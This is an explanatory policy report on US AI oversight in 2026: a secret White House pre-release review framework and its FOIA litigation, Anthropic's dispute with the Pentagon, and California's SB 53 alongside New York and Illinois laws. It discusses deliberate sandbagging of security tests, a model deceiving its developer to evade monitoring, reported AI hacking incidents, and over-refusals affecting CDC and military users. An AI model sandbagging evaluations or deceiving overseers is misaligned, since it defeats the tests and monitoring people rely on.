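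On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a group that says it aims to prevent American democracy from declining into authoritarianism, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the names of its participants and its legal authority. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the administration had launched in July to work with AI companies on finding and fixing software flaws.

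Protect Democracy wanted the agencies to hurry for three reasons. GOLD EAGLE relied on legal protections for companies that share cyber threat information, and those protections would expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. Developers were also releasing new models every few weeks or months, so an answer that took a year would come after the government had applied its rules many times. Finally, Protect Democracy argued in its motion that California legislators, investors and independent evaluators would soon have to make decisions without seeing the rules. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The other three agencies had not answered the substance of the requests when Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

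The science office then sent 132 pages. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything. The pages showed that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

In mid-September the two sides narrowed the request. In a letter on 30 October, the cyber director's office said on behalf of all four agencies that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter. In FOIA cases, such an index lists each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it.

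| Records withheld | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another law), 5 (privileged communications) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

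Some of these claims look stronger than others. The first exemption protects information that the government has properly classified, yet in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the document later. Either way, the government had already shown it to private companies.

The fifth exemption may apply to the framework even though the framework was final. The exemption usually protects advice that officials give before a decision, but it also includes the presidential communications privilege, which can extend to final documents.

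The second record, a draft of the order with a discussion between the cyber director's office and government lawyers, is the government's entire answer to the question of legal authority. The published order cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute. If the draft gives a more specific legal basis, the public has not seen it.

According to the index, officials began sending labs the names of approved partners on 25 June, more than five weeks before they finished the framework. So the government was deciding who could have early access to models before it had finished the rules for making those decisions. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, either because no such document exists or because the search did not find one.

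The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The refusal may not have breached the agreement. The nonprofit's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, had expected that month to agree on a production schedule, and an agency can meet a FOIA schedule by explaining why it is withholding the records. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in early November. A judge can read the disputed records in private before deciding, although American courts usually defer to the government on national security.

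Even a requester who wins may wait months. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* notes that the federal backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. At that speed, five consecutive 30-day model reviews could finish before a requester received the framework.

### The case for secrecy

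In its October letter, the cyber director's office said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also said that the lists of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. The White House has defended the order more broadly as a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security.

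There is a good technical argument for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the score unreliable. This concern arose when CAISI tested GLM-5.2, whose developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a widely used public coding test, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points. On a private test written by CAISI, it trailed by 19 points and also did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The larger gap does not prove that GLM-5.2 was trained on the public questions, because the tests measure different skills, but only the private test could rule out such training as the explanation for a good score.

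In a security review, a developer that wants to avoid a 30-day delay would like its model to score low rather than high, just below the threshold. If the developer knew the threshold and the tests, it could train the model to fail a few of them while keeping most of its hacking ability.

Thresholds can also reveal what the state is able to detect. Suppose the NSA designated any model that could break into a particular kind of industrial control system. A foreign intelligence service would learn from the threshold that the agency could test for this attack and considered it dangerous. It might also infer from a missing test that the agency had overlooked another method of attack. Test results carry the same risk when they describe a flaw that nobody has repaired.

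The names of the trusted partners are sensitive because an attacker who wanted early access to a powerful model could try to steal it from the least secure organisation on the list. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that malicious actors may also target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many models. Developers would probably share less if they expected their answers to become public, which would make the review worse at finding danger.

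These are strong reasons to protect the tests, the thresholds, unrepaired flaws and some partners' names. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the rest of the framework, because an attacker gains little from learning how many days a review lasts or which official signs the decision. Yet the cyber director's office maintained that it could not separate out and release any part of the seven pages.

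### Objections to the secrecy

Some of the criticism came from the president's own party. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina who supported a large role for the NSA, asked the administration in a letter of 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help American researchers and companies improve their own tests, and that CAISI's earlier reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned businesses about unsafe models. This practical objection would apply even if every official behaved perfectly.

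Critics of the administration have worried more about how officials might use the power. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a liberal-leaning law institute, argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) accuses the administration of setting companies against one another for favourable treatment and of retaliating against AI companies that limited the use of their technology. Allen still wants the government to test frontier models rigorously, but objects to secret rules for doing so.

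According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the secrecy prevents companies from finding out why officials excluded them from early access. It also prevents courts from reviewing decisions they cannot identify, and Congress from overseeing a programme whose terms it has not seen. A participating company can read the framework but may still be unable to show that officials treated it arbitrarily, because it does not know how they treated anyone else.

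Large, established companies probably gain from this arrangement. Companies at the August meeting could plan their releases around the rules and ask officials what the vague terms meant, while a new company approaching the frontier may learn the rules only when it needs them. The trusted partners also get early use of the best models, and Protect Democracy points out that independent software developers have no visible way to join them. But companies with weaker models seem likely to fall outside the framework, so they would avoid a review that could delay a launch by a month.

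Favouritism is hard to detect in any system of permits, because officials can nearly always point to some difference between two applicants. In June, Anthropic received a binding directive and lost its existing products, while OpenAI received a request and limited a new one. The jailbreak in Anthropic's case may fully explain the contrast. Another possible explanation is Anthropic's quarrel with the administration earlier in the year over military use of its models. The public evidence fits both explanations, so even if the administration acted fairly, it would have as much trouble proving it as critics would have proving favouritism.

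### What the government could publish

Protect Democracy's complaint seeks the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The same distinction can apply to each part of the review.

| Part of the review | Could be public | Should stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for coverage | Which kinds of model and risk count, what the key terms mean, who decides | Test questions and exact thresholds |
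| Procedure | Time limits, what developers must supply, which offices take part | Where the government keeps models and how it guards them |
| Participants | Participating developers, the criteria for trusted partners, how many there are and of what kind | Names of partners that would become targets |
| Legal authority | The statutes the government relies on and its final legal position | Drafts and privileged advice |
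| Outcomes | Dates of submission and decision, conditions, general reasons | Unrepaired flaws and working methods of attack |
| Appeals | Who hears them, how long they take, how many succeed | Classified evidence, which a reviewer with clearance could read |

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is evidence that this kind of separation can work. CAISI published scores from its private tests and described in general terms what the tests measured, but did not release the questions. For a model under review, the government could delay publishing anything until launch day to avoid revealing the company's plans to competitors.

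Publishing the outcome of each review, including how long it took and what conditions the government imposed, would do the most to expose favouritism. If one company's models regularly cleared in a week and another's took the full month, reporters and legislators could ask why. A few cases would prove little, since some models are more dangerous than others, but a pattern over a dozen releases would be hard to explain away.

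The June restrictions could have come with a notice of this kind. The notice for Anthropic would have stated the legal authority, the general type of risk and what the company had to do to get the controls lifted, without describing the jailbreak. The notice for GPT-5.6 would have stated which office made the request, on what grounds and for how long.

The framework may have no appeals process. None of the leaked accounts mentions one, and the order gives companies no enforceable rights. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can argue with the officials who made the decision, or release the model anyway and risk another directive like the one of 12 June.

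Publication cannot show whether the secret tests are good, because some results are too dangerous to release. In December 2026, the government and the labs withheld the details of newly found weaknesses in internet cryptography for this reason. People with security clearance who do not answer to the reviewing agencies, such as the staff of a congressional intelligence committee, have to check the secret parts of the review. They could compare the NSA's scores with its decisions and report publicly whether it applied the same threshold to every company.

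## Military contracts and what governments disclose about their own use

The US government both reviews and buys frontier models, and its military uses are among the hardest for outsiders to see. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought publicly over a military contract. Anthropic wanted to rule out using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control, while the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

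### How the dispute unfolded

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's military usage policy was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited the two disputed uses.

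That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. He met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was thus treating Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

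Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI signed an agreement covering the military's classified networks the same day. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

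Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it.

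On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

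Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts under the second law. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again. Outlook Business reported that the department planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September.

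### What "lawful use" leaves open

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. If both sides opposed these uses, a contractual ban should barely have constrained the Pentagon. But Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might be about how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". Anthropic told the magazine that the Pentagon's last offer included wording that would let officials disregard the safeguards "at will".

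Much of what people would call surveillance may be legal. American police generally need a warrant to get a phone's location history from the phone company, but government agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. A language model could combine everything for sale about millions of people, which is more than analysts could ever read, into a profile of each person. Anthropic argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

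The main limit on weapons is the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not ban autonomous weapons or define what level is appropriate. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, so an unchanged contract that permits all lawful uses may permit more next year than it does today.

People who think an agency has misread the law can usually take it to court, but they are unlikely to sue over a classified use they have never heard of. The government's reading of the law can be secret too. In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans under a secret interpretation of a 2001 law. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme, which officials had considered lawful for years.

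### OpenAI's guarantees and the published wording

OpenAI announced its agreement on 28 February and claimed that it had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. It also includes some of the contract's clauses, the first of which allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". This is essentially the term Anthropic had refused.

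The company was "confident" that its models could not power autonomous weapons. But the published clause bars the system from independently directing these weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control over a type of weapon, the clause does not bar the system from directing it.

OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes could not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing autonomous systems cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, but the sentence on directing weapons mentions department policy without a date. A court could read that as whatever policy is in force at the time.

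The first version of the surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. This arguably allowed monitoring with some constraints, and data that anyone can buy might not have counted as private. After a backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on new wording, though Axios reported on 3 March that they had not yet signed it. The new text is an improvement because it explicitly covers commercially acquired data, but it prohibits only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. If an analyst searched a foreign dataset and the model also built profiles of the Americans in it, the Pentagon could call that unintentional.

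OpenAI relied most on technical protections. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and have staff with security clearance involved. It said these arrangements would let it "independently verify" that the military respected the red lines. They could make OpenAI's limits stronger than Anthropic's, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means to enforce its policy. But none of these protections appears in the published clauses. A model running in the cloud could also still take part in an attack by selecting a target for a weapon elsewhere to strike.

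In March, The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for the specific contract language and received only links to earlier statements. The news site later sued under FOIA and obtained more than 400 pages of military AI contracts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement of 27 February provides for company engineers to work alongside the military, including at combatant commands. The government redacted all of the agreement's "System Oversight" section, so outsiders could confirm that OpenAI's staff would be present but not whether they could stop anything.

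The records also included a contract document describing versions of OpenAI's models for national security that would have "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would rarely decline a request. OpenAI had said that it would not provide models with their "guardrails off". The company told reporters that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase "minimal refusal rates", and that the signed contract did not include it.

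The request covered only final contracts. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually said that it was not final. The Pentagon promised to supply the correct document but gave no date. OpenAI's account may well be true, and the Pentagon has backed it, but both parties have an interest in that account. As of early September, neither had released the page that would confirm or refute it.

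There can be good reasons to want a low refusal rate. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, whose staff had legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. A military analyst asking about weapons would have the same problem. To judge the Pentagon's reasons, outsiders would need to know which refusals it wanted to remove, and the released pages do not specify them.

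### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that an elected government should not take orders from a vendor, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and that soldiers need to know their equipment will work. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would ever hold "veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The appeals court took this concern seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down during an operation.

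Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private companies to make decisions in warfare that are the state's responsibility.

Anthropic did not claim a right to approve operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported using AI to defend the United States and noted that the military already relied on Claude for work such as intelligence analysis. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, testified that the company had offered a clause disclaiming any power to veto lawful operational decisions. But Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If he is right, the Pentagon had good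 reason to object, since a commander may not have time to call the company.

The best argument for a vendor's limits is that nobody else outside the government may be able to impose any. The public cannot object to a secret use, but the company knows what it is agreeing to supply and can refuse to sign. Its refusal can also make the question public, as Anthropic's did.

After signing a contract, a vendor may know little more than the public about how the government uses its model. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Asking about use can also count against a vendor. After an Anthropic executive questioned another Pentagon supplier about Claude's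 use in a military operation, Michael listed the inquiry among his reasons for calling Anthropic a risk, although Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

Congress could address both sides' concerns by writing the limits into law. The military would then follow rules set by elected legislators, and the limits would apply equally to Anthropic, OpenAI and any cheaper competitor willing to settle for fewer conditions. Someone would still have to check whether the military complied.

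### What the government has to disclose

US rules already provide several ways to learn how agencies use AI. Most of them are much weaker for military and intelligence work.

| Kind of disclosure | What US rules require | What national security removes |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Agencies publish the supplier, value and a short description of most contracts; anyone can request the text under FOIA | Classified contracts stay out of the public database, and officials can redact the text |
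| Inventories of AI uses | Civilian agencies publish a list each year | The Pentagon and intelligence agencies do not have to list individual uses |
| Notice to legislators | The Pentagon must tell committees when it designates a supply chain risk or changes Directive 3000.09; intelligence agencies must keep their committees informed | Officials can classify the notices, so the public and most legislators do not see them |
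| Inspectors general | Each major department has an internal watchdog that audits it and reports to Congress twice a year | The defence secretary can stop an audit that touches on operations or intelligence, but Congress must receive the reasons |
| Courts | People and companies harmed by an agency can sue, and judges normally publish their rulings | Victims of a secret use may be unable to prove it, and the government can withhold evidence as a state secret |
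| Reports on requests to companies | The government publishes yearly figures on some surveillance orders, and companies may publish approximate numbers | Secret requests for user data appear only as totals; no general rule covers requests to loosen a model's safeguards |

OpenAI's publication of its contract clauses on surveillance and weapons is good evidence that military contracts could be more open. The Pentagon went on to negotiate further wording, which OpenAI also posted. An enemy would learn little from knowing that a contract forbids spying on Americans. The Pentagon could publish such limits for every supplier and still redact the systems, places and missions involved.

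Inventories would show how the government uses the models. The White House budget office's April 2025 instructions require civilian agencies to publish such inventories but exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon could publish totals by type of use, such as logistics, intelligence analysis and target selection. These totals would not reveal individual operations, but legislators could see whether a tool bought for paperwork was being used to select targets.

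Legislators can receive secret information, so notifying them avoids the main objection to publication, but it works only if the notice contains useful information. Before designating Anthropic, Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He sent letters to congressional committees, but Lin found that neither the letters nor anything else in the record described which alternatives he had considered. Committee members could demand a better explanation, though members of the president's party may not want to.

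An inspector general can examine records inside the department and does not need to know in advance which classified programme to ask about. But inspectors general depend on the president for their jobs. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025. An inspector general who expects to be dismissed may avoid investigating the most sensitive programmes.

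Courts forced the disclosure of the most information in Anthropic's case. The department did not show the company its written determination and supporting documents until Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits then made public months of emails and draft terms. Anthropic could sue because it had plainly lost business. Someone who suspects that the military used AI to track them would probably be unable to show the harm needed to sue. In 2013, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

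Reports on government requests would cover pressure that never reaches a court. A company could publish how many times officials asked it to relax a safeguard, remove a usage limit or delay a release, and how often it agreed. The public learned that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" only because, according to the government, an official released the wrong document.

### Customer, tester and regulator

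The government's roles as customer, tester and regulator overlap most in the NSA, which belongs to the Department of Defense. According to news reports in Lin's court record, the agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, while the department was defending its claim that Anthropic was a security risk. Under Trump's June order, the NSA's director also decides which new models qualify for government review.

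These roles can distort one another. A government that wants better contract terms can threaten a company with its regulatory powers, as Hegseth did in February. Such a threat also casts doubt on later measures against the company, such as the June export controls. An agency that depends on a model has reasons to play down the model's faults, because publicizing them would embarrass the officials who chose it and might help an adversary.

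Companies also have conflicts of interest. Under the 2025 contracts, all four labs agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of future models. Their advice is valuable because they know more than anyone about those models, but they are advising a customer on what to buy next. A company hoping for a larger contract may also hesitate to report that the customer has broken the current one. Khlaaf considers it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products, and would rely on independent assessment instead.

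Completely separating the testing of models from their purchase and use would be difficult, because few organisations outside the NSA can judge how well a model hacks classified systems. It would also waste what the military learns from daily use. A more practical step would be to ensure that the officials who test a model don't report to those who buy it or negotiate with its maker.

Each side could then report on the other. The government could disclose serious failures of the models it uses, including harmful refusals like those at the public health agency, and state whether the company gave testers the access it had promised. The company could report requests to weaken safeguards and any use that breached its contract. Classified reports could go to the inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees, which do not award contracts. The company would still need access to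 some record of use. Anthropic had no way to see a breach, so it could not have reported one.

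## California's disclosure law and the states that followed it

Since January 2026, California has required large AI companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025. The state attorney general can sue a large company that breaks its own published safety framework, whereas nobody can enforce the White House Accord. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

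### From a vetoed bill to "trust but verify"

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Newsom then asked a group of researchers for advice, and in June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), with principles based on an ethos of "trust but verify". The next month, Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

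*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that regulating early may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own safety practices. In return, they must disclose the evidence behind those practices, and government bodies can check it. Legislators can later use the evidence to write better rules.

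The law as passed relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their compliance. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that an earlier draft would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have assessed whether the company had followed its own safety protocol and sent a summary to the attorney general. Legislators removed this requirement. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state now has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

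### Who owes what

The law covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold comes from Biden's revoked executive order, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. The law's text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and the separate penalty section divide the duties as follows.

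| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
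| Make no false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | Also about compliance with its framework |
| Civil penalty for violations | None in the penalty section | Up to $1 million each |

Much of the law depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so the law does little to expose military uses like those in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

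### The framework and the release report

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a company can write that it brings in outside evaluators once a year, and it breaks the law only if it brings them in less often.

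The law also lets companies lower their standards, as long as they disclose the change. They have to review their framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training and published a new text and its reasons, much as the law prescribes.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card that contains the same information.

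The promises to the Biden White House had no such deadline. Under SB 53, a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would be a violation if the model was above the threshold. Releasing a model to a few customers also counts as deployment, unless they receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could request that version later, but nobody routinely compares it with the published one, so a company that redacts an embarrassing result as a trade secret runs little risk of discovery.

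### Incidents and deadlines

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report needs only the date, a plain description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only developers' reports.

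Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

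These definitions leave out many serious incidents. If a model breaks into a payment network without authorisation and causes $900 million in damage but injures nobody, then on the most natural reading the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. Nor does the developer have to report a theft of model weights that injures nobody, even though the thief could use them to do serious harm a year later.

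Within months, the omission meant that the law did not cover an attack by OpenAI's models on outside systems, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Wiener called the omission a mistake. The law probably would not have covered the Claude break-ins that Anthropic announced in July either, since Anthropic reported no injuries and the damage was far below $1 billion.

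The deadline also starts only when a company discovers a case, which favours companies that do not look for them. Anthropic found its four cases by searching hundreds of millions of transcripts. A developer that never ran such a search would have discovered nothing and would owe no report, however strict the deadline.

### False statements and fines

The ban on false statements may be the law's most useful provision. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models or about how they manage those risks. The ban applies in any setting, including interviews and advertisements, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This exemption protects a company that tested carefully and reached a wrong conclusion, but it also requires the attorney general to find out what the company knew when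 it made the statement.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue under this section, not injured people or rival companies. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.005 percent for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A fine of this size is unlikely to delay a major release. A lawsuit could hurt a company more than the fine, because the attorney general could demand internal records and a court would rule publicly on whether the company had misled people.

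The penalty section does not apply to companies below the revenue threshold. A start-up with the world's most capable model and $100 million in revenue would have to report incidents, but that section sets no fine for failing to do so.

### What New York and Illinois added

Like California's law, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The three laws differ mainly in how quickly companies must report incidents to the state and who checks what the companies say.

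New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. California allows 15 days for critical incidents, or 24 hours for the most urgent ones. Reporting within 72 hours rather than 15 days helps if other companies need a warning, but engineers may not know the cause by then, so the first report is likely to lack detail. New York's act has no whistleblower rule, while California's protects employees who report serious dangers.

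New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A permanent office could build the expertise to notice when a framework has become vaguer from one year to the next, which may be harder for an emergency agency with many other duties.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), no other American jurisdiction required this at the time. California had removed a similar requirement from its own bill a year earlier. An auditor who can see internal records could find test results that the company left out of its published report.

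A developer that operates nationwide will probably follow the strictest rule on each point, since it would have little reason to withhold the findings of an Illinois audit from the teams that deal with California. The consultancy KPMG (2026) suggests that the three laws could together become a "de facto" national standard. CSIS also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks.

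### The first year in California

Outsiders can judge the law's first year only from the frameworks and release reports that companies publish. Companies send incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use to the state, and the law exempts both from California's public records act. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* directs companies to submit them to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, but the public does not know how many the center has received.

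The Office of Emergency Services must begin reporting on the incidents on 1 January 2027, in anonymised and aggregated form. This will be hard to do well because so few companies train models of this size. The details that would help other developers learn from an incident could also identify the company involved, and removing them may leave little more than a count of incidents.

A penalty would be easier to see, since the attorney general has to go to court to get one. No such case was publicly known by early December 2026. Companies could have complied, their frameworks could have been too loose to violate, or nobody could have been checking closely. The law produces too little public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

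According to Singer and colleagues, the law's effect still depends on how it is carried out, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They consider the law a critical first step but want more capacity to evaluate models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Their report also shows how few people have the relevant expertise. Since working on it, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

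### A model just below the threshold

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models fell below 10²⁶ operations, which exposed a problem for California. The disclosure appeared in Jared Kaplan's article *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), about how to slow AI development safely.

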